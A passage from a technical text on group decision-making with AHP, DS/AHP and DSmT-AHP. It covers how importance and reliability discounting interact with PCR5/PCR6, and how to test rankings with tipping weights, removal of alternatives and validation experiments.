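With importance discounting, however, a source with no importance can make another source's opinion more extreme, though one would expect it to have no effect. Smarandache and colleagues give such a source a factor of zero, which puts all its mass on the empty set. Suppose it is combined with a source that has 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. A recovers 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent, of its mass, and B recovers 0.2/1.2, or 17 per cent. After rescaling, A has 0.914 and B has 0.086.

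A small positive factor has a similar effect. If the second person is evenly divided between A and B and has a factor of 0.1, A rises from 0.8 to 0.887. At full importance, the same divided opinion would lower A to 0.718. An analyst can leave out members with a factor of zero, but leaving out everyone with a low factor would defeat the purpose of weighting.

### The three steps for one decision maker

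DSmT-AHP turns judgements into masses, combines the masses across the criteria, and chooses an alternative from the result.

In the first step, the decision maker fills in one comparison matrix for each criterion. The rows can be single alternatives or subsets, and a zero marks a comparison they did not make. The masses come from the principal eigenvector, as in DS/AHP. Unlike in DS/AHP, the decision maker can also compare subsets with one another, the subsets can overlap, and the criterion's weight does not enter the matrix.

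Dezert and colleagues give an example in which a buyer compares three cars on two criteria. On fuel economy, the buyer compares {A} and {B, C} only with Θ. On reliability, the buyer judges {A} to be twice as good as {B}, three times as good as {B, C} and four times as good as {A, C}. The buyer also judges {A, C} to be twice as good as {B}, and {B, C} five times as good as {B}, but does not compare {A, C} with {B, C}.

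The extra comparisons make it possible to detect contradictions, and these answers contain a large one. The buyer judged {A} twice as good as {B} and {B, C} five times as good as {B}, which implies that {B, C} is 2.5 times as good as {A}. But the buyer also judged {A} three times as good as {B, C}. Saaty's usual index would show hardly any inconsistency, because the missing comparison leaves two zeros in the matrix. These zeros lower the largest eigenvalue to almost exactly 4, the value for a perfectly consistent matrix of four items. The eigenvalue method for incomplete matrices would avoid this mistake, because it fills the gaps before computing the index.

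A buyer's judgment that {B, C} is five times as good as {B} is also hard to interpret, because B belongs to both sets. The calculation treats the judgment as a ratio of masses, but the buyer may only mean that car C is better than car B.

In the second step, the analyst uses each criterion's priority as its importance factor, applies importance discounting and combines the criteria with the extended PCR5. In the example, reliability is three times as important as fuel economy, so their importance factors are 0.75 and 0.25. If the criteria are equally important, Dezert and colleagues use ordinary PCR5 without discounting.

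| Set | Fuel economy | Reliability | Combined, no discounting | Combined, factors 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.089 | 0.500 | 0.384 | 0.517 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.121 | 0.116 | 0.086 |
| {C} | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.036 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.122 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| {B, C} | 0.534 | 0.257 | 0.389 | 0.296 |
| Θ | 0.377 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |

The last column corrects an error in the paper. The text assigns the reliability mass of 0.1208 to {B}, but the tables for the weighted case assign it to {A, B}, so the paper gives A a mass of 0.521 instead of 0.517. Dezert and Tacnet repeat the error in a later account of the method. The correction does not change the choice of A, but it moves B from just behind C into second place on belief, plausibility and pignistic probability.

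In the third step, the decision maker chooses by belief, plausibility or pignistic probability. Dezert and colleagues associate belief with a pessimistic buyer and plausibility with an optimistic one. Without discounting, the pessimistic buyer chooses A, which has the highest belief (0.384), and the optimistic buyer chooses B, which has the highest plausibility (0.505, compared with 0.430 for A). With the weights, A leads on every measure, and its belief of 0.517 exceeds the plausibility of both rivals (about 0.40).

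Dezert and colleagues compare this result with a weighted average of the two criteria's masses and count its narrower intervals between belief and plausibility as an advantage. With the slip corrected, A's interval is 0.066 wide under DSmT-AHP and 0.186 wide under the average. But a narrower interval is an improvement only if the evidence supports it. A's belief is higher than it was on either criterion alone, although the evidence on fuel economy mostly favoured the other two cars. Without discounting, the combination lowered A's belief to 0.384. Much of the increase in A's belief comes from the empty set, which returns proportionally more to large masses than to small ones.

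### The group version

For a group, each member first carries out the three steps as far as a combined set of masses. The analyst then discounts each member's masses by that person's importance weight, combines everyone with the extended rule and rescales. If the members have equal importance, the group can use ordinary PCR5 or PCR6, and Dezert and colleagues also allow Dempster's rule when there is little conflict. They give no worked example for a group, but the mechanic and the driver can supply one. The mechanic has a factor of 1, and the driver has a factor of either 1 or 0.5:

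| Set | PCR5, driver at full weight | PCR5, driver's importance factor 0.5 | Dempster's rule, driver's retention factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.405 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| {A, B} | 0.294 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| {C} | 0.161 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| {A, C} | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Θ | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.159 |

The last column uses Beynon's method of weighting members. Compared with that method, importance discounting leaves less ignorance and more support for C, the driver's favourite. Ignorance still rises from 0.080 to 0.097, although the driver's lower rank is unrelated to what anyone knows. It rises because the mechanic's mass on Θ conflicts with the driver's mass on the empty set, and part of the product of these two masses is returned to Θ.

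This effect is much stronger in the case that best supports separating importance from reliability. When the President had no view and the scientist had a retention factor of 0.3 because of rank, Beynon's method turned the scientist's 0.9 on one option and 0.1 on Θ into 0.27 and 0.73. Suppose the group instead uses 0.3 as an importance factor and gives the President a factor of 1. The scientist then has 0.27 on the option, 0.03 on Θ and 0.70 on the empty set. The President's mass is all on Θ, so it conflicts with the 0.70 on the empty set, and 0.41 of that goes to Θ. After rescaling, the option has 0.38 and Θ has 0.62.

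DSmT-AHP therefore reduces the problem but does not solve it. The group could leave the President out of the combination, since someone with no view has nothing to contribute, and the scientist's masses would return to 0.9 and 0.1. But this does not help when an important member knows a little. Dezert and colleagues criticise weighted averaging because a wholly ignorant source changes the average, but such a source also changes the result of their own rule whenever any other source has a factor below 1.

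The winner under DSmT-AHP can depend on the size of the importance factors as well as their ratio, because Smarandache and colleagues do not require the factors to sum to one. In the earlier example, where the winner under Beynon's method depended on the scale, the first member puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and the second, who counts double, puts 0.35 on A and 0.65 on B. A wins by 0.513 to 0.487 with factors of 1/3 and 2/3, but B wins by 0.518 to 0.482 with factors of 1/2 and 1. DSmT-AHP therefore still has this weakness, even though it moves the removed mass to the empty set, and a group using it has to fix the scale before it sees anyone's masses.

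### Using reliability and importance together

A member can have a low rank and also be unreliable. Smarandache and colleagues want to allow for both, but the result depends on which discount the analyst applies first. In their example, one source has a reliability factor α of 0.8 and an importance factor β of 0.9, and assigns a mass of 0.8 to A. Either order reduces this mass to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576. The source ends with 0.18 on Θ and 0.10 on the empty set if reliability comes first, and with 0.20 and 0.08 if importance comes first.

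The difference of 0.02 is (1 − α)(1 − β), the part of the mass that both discounts would remove. Whichever discount is applied second determines where that part goes. The difference can be much larger, such as 0.35 for a source with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

Smarandache and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. In the first, the analyst discounts every source for reliability and importance in both orders, combines each version with the extended PCR5, rescales, and averages the two results. In their example with three sources, the value for A is 0.574 when reliability comes first and 0.493 when importance does, so the average is 0.533. Ignorance is 0.325 in one order and 0.377 in the other, for an average of 0.351. In the second, the analyst combines the sources once with only the reliability factors and once with only the importance factors, then averages those results. Smarandache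 and colleagues consider the second method simpler and easier to trace.

There is a reason to apply reliability before importance, although averaging treats the two orders as equally good. A group can judge how reliable a person's evidence is before it decides how much say the person should have. If the importance factor is zero, this order correctly puts all of the person's mass on the empty set. The reverse order moves the share 1 − α to Θ, so an unreliable person with no say still adds ignorance to the group's result. An analyst who accepts this argument needs only one calculation and can report the other order as a check.

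### Cost and justification

The number of products to compute grows quickly with both the number of alternatives and the number of sources. A set of *n* alternatives has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so three people judging ten textbooks could produce more than a billion products. In practice, people give mass to only a few sets, and three people with four sets each produce 64 products. But twenty judges with four sets each would produce more than a trillion. With four cars, Dempster's rule could add these judges one at a time, with at most 60 products per step. Adding judges one at a time under PCR5 or PCR6 would make the result depend on their order.

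Dezert, Dezert and Smarandache concede that both rules can become computationally intractable, but accept this in exchange for better results. In *Canonical Decomposition of Basic Belief Assignment for Decision-Making Support*, Dezert and Smarandache avoid the exponential growth in computation by splitting each source into simpler parts, but their decomposition applies to questions with two possible answers. Most committees are small enough that the amount of computation doesn't matter, but it does matter for a large survey.

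A more basic objection is that no theory of evidence requires proportional sharing. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) calls PCR5 "the most mathematically exact redistribution" of the conflict because the rule retraces the steps of the multiplication and returns mass only to the sets involved. This describes the procedure accurately, but a redistribution can be exact only relative to some standard, and PCR5 has no counterpart to the coded messages that justify Dempster's rule.

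PCR5 does not meet one standard, ordinary probability. Suppose two cars, A and B, are equally likely beforehand, and two independent tests each make A four times as likely as B. Together the tests make A sixteen times as likely as B, so its probability is 0.941. If each test puts 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, Dempster's rule also gives 0.941, but PCR5 gives 0.896. PCR5 treats the products of 0.8 and 0.2 as conflict to be divided between A and B, although they only reflect each test's uncertainty.

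PCR5 is easier to defend when the conflict probably means that somebody is wrong and nobody knows who, as is often the case in committees. Discarding the conflict can then leave all the mass on an option that neither person supported, while redistributing it keeps both serious candidates open. If a group can estimate how often its members are wrong, a better option is to apply reliability discounts before combining their judgments.

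The number of versions also suggests that the principle leaves much undecided. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* introduced five increasingly sophisticated rules, PCR1 to PCR5, and PCR6 followed. Smarandache and Dezert later modified PCR5 and PCR6 to account for how much the sets overlap.

### When an ignorant source changes the result

A person who puts all their mass on Θ should not affect anyone else's result. PCR5 meets this condition for two sources at full importance, because Θ overlaps every non-empty set, so no conflict arises. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* offered a general proof, and *An introduction to DSmT* repeated the claim in 2009, on the grounds that intersecting a set with Θ leaves the set unchanged, so Θ gets no share of the conflict.

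With three or more sources, the general formula does give Θ a share. Suppose one person supports A, another supports B and a third knows nothing. The product of their masses is conflict because A and B have no alternative in common, but PCR5 also returns some of it to the third person's Θ. Dezert, Dezert and Smarandache show how much this matters by adding a wholly ignorant fourth source to three others:

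| Rule | A, three sources | A, four sources | Ignorance, three sources | Ignorance, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR5 | 0.723 | 0.655 | 0.094 | 0.201 |
| PCR6 | 0.743 | 0.647 | 0.094 | 0.225 |
| PCR5+ | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| PCR6+ | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Adding more ignorant sources has no further effect under PCR5, because it multiplies their masses on Θ, and 1 × 1 is still 1. PCR6 adds these masses, so Θ receives a growing share of the conflicting mass. Ignorance in this example therefore rises towards a limit of 0.373, because the other 0.627 of the mass was never in conflict. Letting ignorant members change the result is a serious fault in a method for committees, where several people may have no view on a question.

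The last two rules in the table, PCR5+ and PCR6+, are the repair they propose. Both rules check the sets in each conflicting product, starting with the largest. If a set contains all the others, it gets no share, and the rules then check the next largest against those that remain. In a product of {A}, {B, C}, {A, C}, {A, B, C} and Θ, for example, the rules drop Θ and then {A, B, C}, and divide the product among the remaining three. Θ contains every other set, so it never gets a share, and a wholly ignorant source therefore has no effect. They prove this for any number of sources.

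The repair also helps with sources that provide very little information. In another example, two sources disagree and a third puts 0.99 on Θ. Combining the first two gives {A, B} a mass of 0.465. Adding the third lowers this to 0.286 under PCR5 and puts 0.381 on Θ, while PCR5+ gives {A, B} 0.464 and leaves nothing on Θ. The new rules still require the analyst to combine all the sources at once. The test depends only on which sets occur, not on their masses, so the analyst can run it in advance.

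For DSmT-AHP, the new rules solve the problem only when all the sources have full importance. Dezert, Dezert and Smarandache define the rules for masses with nothing on the empty set, but importance discounting puts mass there. The test cannot simply be extended to the empty set, because every set contains it, and {A} would lose its share in a product of {A} and the empty set. Such products account for most of the effect of the importance factors in the example with factors of 0.2 and 0.8. A group with unequal weights therefore still needs another way to keep a member who knows nothing from changing the result.

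## Choosing a method and testing the result

### How much weight changes the winner

Suppose two experts, whose weights sum to one, are choosing between A and B. Expert 1 assigns 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and expert 2 assigns 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. Smarandache and colleagues used these figures to illustrate importance discounting. The *tipping weight*, which is the weight expert 1 needs for A to win, depends on the method.

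Let *w* be expert 1's weight. Under a weighted arithmetic mean, A gets 0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*), or 0.4 + 0.4*w*. This exceeds one half when *w* is above 0.25.

Under a weighted geometric mean, only the ratio of A to B affects which one wins. This ratio is 4 for expert 1 and 2/3 for expert 2. If expert 1 has weight *w* and expert 2 has weight 1 − *w*, the merged ratio is 4^*w* × (2/3)^(1 − *w*), and A wins when this is above 1. A and B tie when *w* ln 4 = (1 − *w*) ln 1.5, which gives *w* = 0.405/(1.386 + 0.405) = 0.23, so A wins when expert 1's weight is above 0.23.

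The two discounting methods require more. The table also shows the result if the group gives expert 1 a weight of 0.27:

| Method | Tipping weight | A at 0.27 | B at 0.27 | Ignorance at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.23 | 0.520 | 0.480 | none |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 0.25 | 0.508 | 0.492 | none |
| Importance discounting, extended PCR5 | 0.30 | 0.479 | 0.521 | none |
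| Reliability discounting, Dempster's rule | 0.30 | 0.376 | 0.402 | 0.222 |

With Dempster's rule, a low weight reduces an expert's influence twice. Discounting multiplies expert 1's masses by *w*. It also leaves expert 2 with a mass of only *w* on Θ, and expert 1's opinion is preserved intact only where it is combined with that mass. Expert 1's margin of 0.6 for A is therefore multiplied by *w*², and expert 2's margin of 0.2 for B by (1 − *w*)². The scaling of the weights matters too. If the group leaves expert 2 undiscounted, expert 1 needs a factor of about 0.5 under either discounting method, which corresponds to a weight of a third.

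All the methods give the same winner if expert 1's weight is below 0.23 or above one third. Between those values, the winner depends on the method, and a group would need to be very sure of its weights to say that expert 1 deserves 0.27 rather than 0.22.

### Four checks

A group can test a result by finding the weight at which each member would change it, removing each alternative in turn, and changing the synthesis or combination rule. It can also report the level of ignorance beside the ranking.

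**Tipping weights.** To find one member's tipping weight in a larger group, the analyst changes that member's weight, keeping the others in proportion, until the leading alternative ties with its rival. With arithmetic averaging, if the other members together prefer the leading alternative by a margin *M* and this member prefers the rival by *d*, the tipping weight is *M*/(*M* + *d*). With the other rules, the analyst has to recalculate the result at a series of weights. If the tipping weight is close to the assigned one, the decision depends on how the group set its weights, and the analyst should report a tie if nobody can defend the difference between the two.

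Criterion weights need the same check. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), a case study of retired coal sites in the United States, divides the gap between two alternatives' totals by the difference in their scores on a criterion. This gives the change in that criterion's weight that would reverse their order. In the distributive totals for the four cars, A leads C by 0.114, and C scores 0.261 higher on fuel economy. The weight of fuel economy would have to rise by 0.437, from 0.280 to 0.717 before rescaling, for C to catch A, so A's first place is secure. C's second place is insecure because cutting the same weight by 17 per cent puts D ahead of it.

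The analyst can trace this back to the buyer's answers. The buyer judged reliability three times as important as fuel economy, and C would overtake A only if that ratio fell below 0.71, which would mean the buyer considered fuel economy more important. To test the effect of errors in all the answers at once, the analyst can copy the simulation in *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), which starts from known priorities, adds errors of up to 30 per cent to the judgements and measures how far the priorities move.

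Averages over many cases can hide those in which a ranking is less stable. *CAPE* (2026), a paper on ranking software vulnerabilities with weights from AHP, tests the effect of lowering and raising each weight by half in 30 cases. The median correlation with the original order is at least 0.93 for every weight, where 1 means the same order. But halving either of two weights brings the correlation below 0.90 in more than a third of the cases.

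Testing a ranking by changing only the weights can also make it look more stable than it is. *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) studies PROMETHEE II, a method that ranks alternatives by how strongly each outperforms the others in pairs, and computes the smallest change that would put each alternative first. In a ranking of cities, shifting the weights by 1.25 per cent reverses Stockholm and Hong Kong. But if the user can also alter the functions that turn a difference in score into a strength of preference, every city can reach first place without any change in the weights. The paper reports these changes separately for each decision maker, so a group can see who would have to compromise, and by how much.

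**Removing alternatives.** If two alternatives swap ranks when a third is removed, the group should first ask whether anyone had learned something new from the third. If not, the calculation caused the swap. In ordinary AHP, this is usually because the criterion weights refer to the whole list, and the group can fix it by tying the weights to particular alternatives and then repeating the check. In DS/AHP, the cause may be the number of subsets.

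This check can also catch faults in new methods. Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, argues that weighted arithmetic and geometric means may give inconsistent rankings, and that only a weighted sum of *z-scores* is valid. A z-score is an alternative's distance from the average of the listed alternatives, in standard deviations. In Wolfert's example, the third alternative scores −0.394 and ranks above the fourth, which scores −0.439. If the first alternative is deleted and the z-scores are recalculated, the fourth ranks above the third, with −0.116 against −0.225, although no original score or weight has changed. The order reverses because the average and standard deviation depend on which alternatives are listed, as the column sums do in the distributive rule.

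Recomputing a result under different rules shows whether it depends on the choice of rule. For ordinary AHP, this means trying the three synthesis rules, both the eigenvector and the row geometric mean, and both routes for merging members' work. For belief functions, it means trying Dempster's rule and PCR6 with the same discounts. *A two-step fusion process for multi-criteria decision applied to natural hazards* (Tacnet, Batton-Hubert and Dezert, 2010) gives an example of a result that holds under both rules. Two experts, with retention factors of 0.5 and 0.7, assess how sensitive an avalanche path is. "Medium sensitivity" gets a mass of 0.63 under Dempster's rule and 0.62 under PCR6, far more than any other class.

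If the winner does change, either the top alternatives are very close or the rules rest on different assumptions about something the group has not discussed, such as whether strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. In the second case, the group should discuss that question, because members who choose a rule after seeing which alternative each one selects are in effect choosing the alternative directly.

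**Reporting ignorance.** The analyst should report the ranking with each alternative's belief and plausibility and the mass on Θ. If the top alternative's belief is below a rival's plausibility, more information could reverse the ranking. The analyst should also repeat the calculation without discounts to show how much of the ignorance comes from the weights. With ordinary AHP, the group can at least list which comparisons each member guessed or left out.

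### Tests against known quantities

A result that passes all four checks is stable, but it may still be wrong. The main evidence that AHP gives correct answers comes from tests like the drinks exercise and the chairs. Rozann Saaty (2007), in *Validating the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, collects thirteen of them. In one, a person compared the areas of five figures in pairs:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
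|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority from comparisons | 0.490 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| True share of the area | 0.471 | 0.050 | 0.234 | 0.149 | 0.096 |

Another judge lifted five objects two at a time and estimated each one's share of the total weight to within 0.02. The collection also reports that the children's answers in the chair trial had a consistency ratio of 0.14, above Saaty's limit, but their priorities of 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05 were still close to the true shares of light.

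Engineering students did less well at estimating the relative electricity use of seven appliances. Their compatibility index was 1.455, far above the usual limit of 1.10, mainly because they estimated the radio's share at 0.016 when it was actually 0.003. Without the radio, the index falls to 1.024. Rozann Saaty justifies removing it by the rule that no item in a matrix should be more than nine times another. But the hairdryer stays in, even though the electric range uses about fourteen times as much electricity. Dropping an item because its estimate turned out badly makes the method look more accurate than it was.

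She also writes that all the examples were known successes and that one reason for collecting them was to promote the theory. The examples therefore show that pairwise comparison can work well when people know roughly how large things are, but not how often it fails.

von Solms (2011), in *Validity of the AHP/ANP*, explains why such tests say little about committees. Research on group decisions separates tasks that have a demonstrable answer from tasks that call for a judgement. With a demonstrable answer, the truth tends to win the discussion. On matters of judgement the majority tends to win, and if members differ greatly in status, power does. The people in the validation exercises had no positions to defend, whereas a committee choosing a budget often does. No test on drinks or chairs can show that a priority of 0.6 for reliability is right, because there is no true figure to compare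 it with.

von Solms would judge AHP by criteria that matter to the people deciding. That is reasonable for preferences, though a group can be content with a procedure that led it to a poor car. Defenders also point to AHP's popularity, arguing that people would not keep using a method that gave useless results. Popularity is weak evidence, since few users ever find out what another method would have recommended.

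### Experiments with real choices

Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2010), in *Does AHP help us make a choice?*, tested AHP by giving 21 students £15 each to buy one of five boxes of chocolates and letting them keep the change. The students ranked the boxes after tasting them, again after filling in the AHP comparisons, and once more after seeing AHP's ranking. Only three boxes, picked at random, would be on sale at the end, so the students had a reason to rank all five carefully. The analysis covers the 19 students who tasted the chocolates.

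AHP's ranking matched one of the student's own rankings, or differed only by a swap of two adjacent boxes, in 61 per cent of 57 comparisons. Random rankings would come that close about 4 per cent of the time. Twelve students put the same box first in all three of their own rankings, and AHP put it first for 11 of them. Only 31 per cent of the students met the consistency limit of 0.1, but those who missed it did not change their minds more than the others.

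This is good evidence that AHP captures what people already prefer, at least when one criterion dominates, as taste did here. It is weaker evidence that AHP improves a choice. After seeing AHP's ranking, six students moved towards it and none moved away. But for ten students, the final ranking was closer to the one they gave before seeing AHP's than to AHP's, and for only three was it closer to AHP's. Ishizaka and colleagues conclude that it could be unwise to decide by the AHP ranking alone.

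People may also move towards a computer's ranking out of deference. In a later experiment, half of the participants saw a falsified AHP ranking, and only that half revised their choices under its influence. This suggests that users' willingness to follow AHP is poor evidence that its advice is good.

The experiments are small and concern personal purchases, so they provide little evidence about weighted committees. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) tabulates many of these experiments, including studies of 8 to 180 students who chose rooms, meals, cars or study programmes.

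No comparable experiment on DS/AHP or DSmT-AHP seems to exist. In the 2014 review of DS/AHP, Beynon cites other researchers' calls for psychological experiments and for tests on large, complex problems. One useful and easy test would be to ask people to judge subsets of drinks or appliances, some familiar and some not, and see whether the ignorance figure is higher where their answers are less accurate. The way DS/AHP calculates the figure suggests that it would not be.

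### Use in practice

Researchers have applied DS/AHP to fire-extinguishing systems, urban power planning, flood risk and the detection of attackers by surveillance systems, among other problems. But Beynon, who invented the method, doubts that it has become what he hoped, and gives several reasons. It had no full-time champion. It was also hard to explain, and conference talks to operations researchers were largely spent teaching them Dempster-Shafer theory. Specialists in belief functions already knew the theory but were never really brought in. An undergraduate wrote some software on a summer scheme, but nobody distributed it, and Beynon no longer has a working copy. Later researchers gave their versions new names, such as Belief AHP, DSmT-AHP and TIN-DS/AHP, which divided the attention the method received.

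The point about software is convincing because ordinary AHP, by contrast, had a commercial program by 1983. Beynon also allows that DS/AHP may not be good enough in its present form. The zeros in its matrix and the lack of a consistency check give that view some support, and free software would not have fixed either problem.

The longest-running work in this line concerns avalanches and torrents in the French Alps. Tacnet, Dezert and Batton-Hubert, in *AHP and Uncertainty Theories for Decision Making using the ER-MCDA Methodology*, use AHP to draw the hierarchy and weight the criteria, but do not compare avalanche paths in pairs. An expert might be 75 per cent confident that 8 to 15 people live below a path in winter. The method converts this interval into masses on classes of sensitivity (none, low, medium and high). It then combines the experts' assessments on each criterion, discounting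 for reliability, and finally combines the results across criteria, discounting for importance. As in Saaty's absolute measurement, adding a path to the list cannot affect the assessments of the others.

This approach is still in use. In *Multi-criteria decision-making methods in the context of imperfect information*, Tacnet, Dezert and Carladous (2025) use it to assess the effectiveness of check dams, the barriers that engineers build across torrents to limit erosion. They acknowledge that it is difficult to get the approach accepted, because people understand simple methods despite their drawbacks, powerful methods are hard to see inside, and decision makers do not like to see uncertainty. They also report a rare test against outcomes, for a related method that sorts storm clouds by physical measurements. It predicted 95 per cent of lightning correctly, with 29 per cent false alarms. This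 result is encouraging for the use of belief functions to combine data from instruments, but the test involved no human preferences.

Ordinary AHP can also take its pairwise comparisons from data instead of people. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) computes them from statistical distances in the data, so they are consistent by construction. Saaty's consistency ratio is then uninformative, and a user has to test the data and the distance measure instead.

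### Later methods

Three later methods address faults described in earlier sections. *BF-TOPSIS* combines belief functions with TOPSIS, an older technique that ranks alternatives by their closeness to an ideal. In *Evaluation of Efficiency of Torrential Protective Structures With New BF-TOPSIS Methods*, Carladous, Tacnet and colleagues (2016) compare it with AHP and cost-benefit analysis on a real choice of flood protection and find it less prone to rank reversal than AHP.

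The method starts from each alternative's scores on each criterion. It adds up the amounts by which the alternative beats the others, and divides by the largest such sum for that criterion to get the mass in the alternative's favour. It calculates the mass against the alternative in the same way, from the amounts by which the alternative loses, and assigns the remainder to Θ. For example, using the AHP priorities for reliability as scores, car D beats B and C by a total of 0.3205. The largest total is A's, at 0.8932, so the mass in D's favour is 0.3205/0.8932 = 0.36. The mass against D is 0.25, and the remaining 0.39 goes to Θ. The method then measures how far these masses are from those of a perfect alternative and a worthless one, and averages these distances across criteria using the criterion weights.

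The method handles a missing score conveniently, by putting all the mass on Θ. But D's 0.39 does not reflect a lack of knowledge, because the scores were exact. The sums also depend on the whole list, and without A, D would have a mass of 1 in its favour. The method therefore reduces the risk of rank reversal but does not exclude it. It also needs exact scores, so Carladous, Tacnet and colleagues (2016), in *Applying ER-MCDA and BF-TOPSIS to Decide on Effectiveness of Torrent Protection*, first derive a coarse ranking from experts' imprecise assessments, then refine it with BF-TOPSIS.

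*SPOTIS* prevents rank reversals caused by changing the list of alternatives. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues explain in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support* that the designer fixes an ideal solution and a lower and an upper bound for each criterion, and the method compares each alternative only with that ideal. The bounds, rather than the list, set the scale of each criterion. Doubling a criterion's range halves the effect of every difference on it, as halving its weight would. Two designers who use the same weights but different bounds can therefore reach different rankings, but the bounds are visible and fixed in advance. *Incorporating Performance Ordering in MCDA*, by Shekhovtsov, Dezert and Sałabun, later generalises the method to deal with ties and near-ties, which can remain even when the weights are well chosen.

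The *evidential reasoning rule*, which Jian-Bo Yang and Dong-Ling Xu published in 2013, gives each source both a weight *w* and a reliability *r*. For two sources with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, the combined support for a set *S*, before rescaling, is

(1 − *r*₂)*w*₁*m*₁(*S*) + (1 − *r*₁)*w*₂*m*₂(*S*) + *w*₁*w*₂ × (sum of *m*₁(*X*)*m*₂(*Y*) over all *X* and *Y* whose intersection is *S*)

Each source's opinion therefore counts on its own in proportion to the other source's unreliability. If both sources are fully reliable, only the last term remains, the weights cancel, and the result is the same as under Dempster's rule. For the two experts at the start of this section, A then wins at any weight above zero. The tipping weight is 0.18 if both experts have a reliability of 0.5, and 0.30 if each expert's reliability equals their weight.

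The rule also does better in the example with the President. If the scientist is fully reliable, a President with no view leaves the scientist's masses at 0.9 and 0.1, however low the scientist's rank. If the scientist's reliability is below 1, the President's ignorance again affects the result. The group has to supply both a weight and a reliability for each member, and the tipping weights show that the reliabilities can matter as much as the weights.

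### Which method to use

Ordinary AHP is the best starting point when there are no more than about seven alternatives, the members know all of them, and they disagree mostly about values. It has a consistency check and some experimental support, and members can follow the arithmetic. The group should use row geometric means and, if it will choose only one alternative, tie its criterion weights to particular alternatives.

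DS/AHP is worth its extra difficulty when the question is largely factual, the list is long, and each member knows only part of it. It also needs reasonably independent sources and weights that represent expertise. The analyst should fill the gaps in the matrix instead of entering zeros, ask a few redundant questions, and set each retention factor directly.

DSmT-AHP suits a narrower set of cases, in which a small group has sharply conflicting judgements, somebody is probably wrong but nobody knows who, and weights reflect rank. The group should set the scale of the importance factors beforehand, combine all members' judgements at once, and use PCR6 if there are more than two members. It should not use the method when an important member has little to say.

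None of the three methods fits a choice that depends on uncertain events, such as whether to build a dam when its value depends on the size of the next flood. Such a decision needs a separate payoff for each option in each scenario. Tacnet and Dezert, in *Cautious OWA and Evidential Reasoning for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, give an example with three options and four scenarios. A cautious person who looks only at each option's worst outcome chooses the third option, and one who treats the scenarios as equally likely chooses the second.

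A group can also use two methods in turn, but it should not use the results of one directly as inputs to the other. The probability that a car is the most reliable does not measure how reliable it is, so it should not be used in AHP's weighted sum. A department with ten textbooks to choose from could use DS/AHP to find the three best supported by its lecturers' partial knowledge, have everyone read those three, and then compare them in pairs using AHP.
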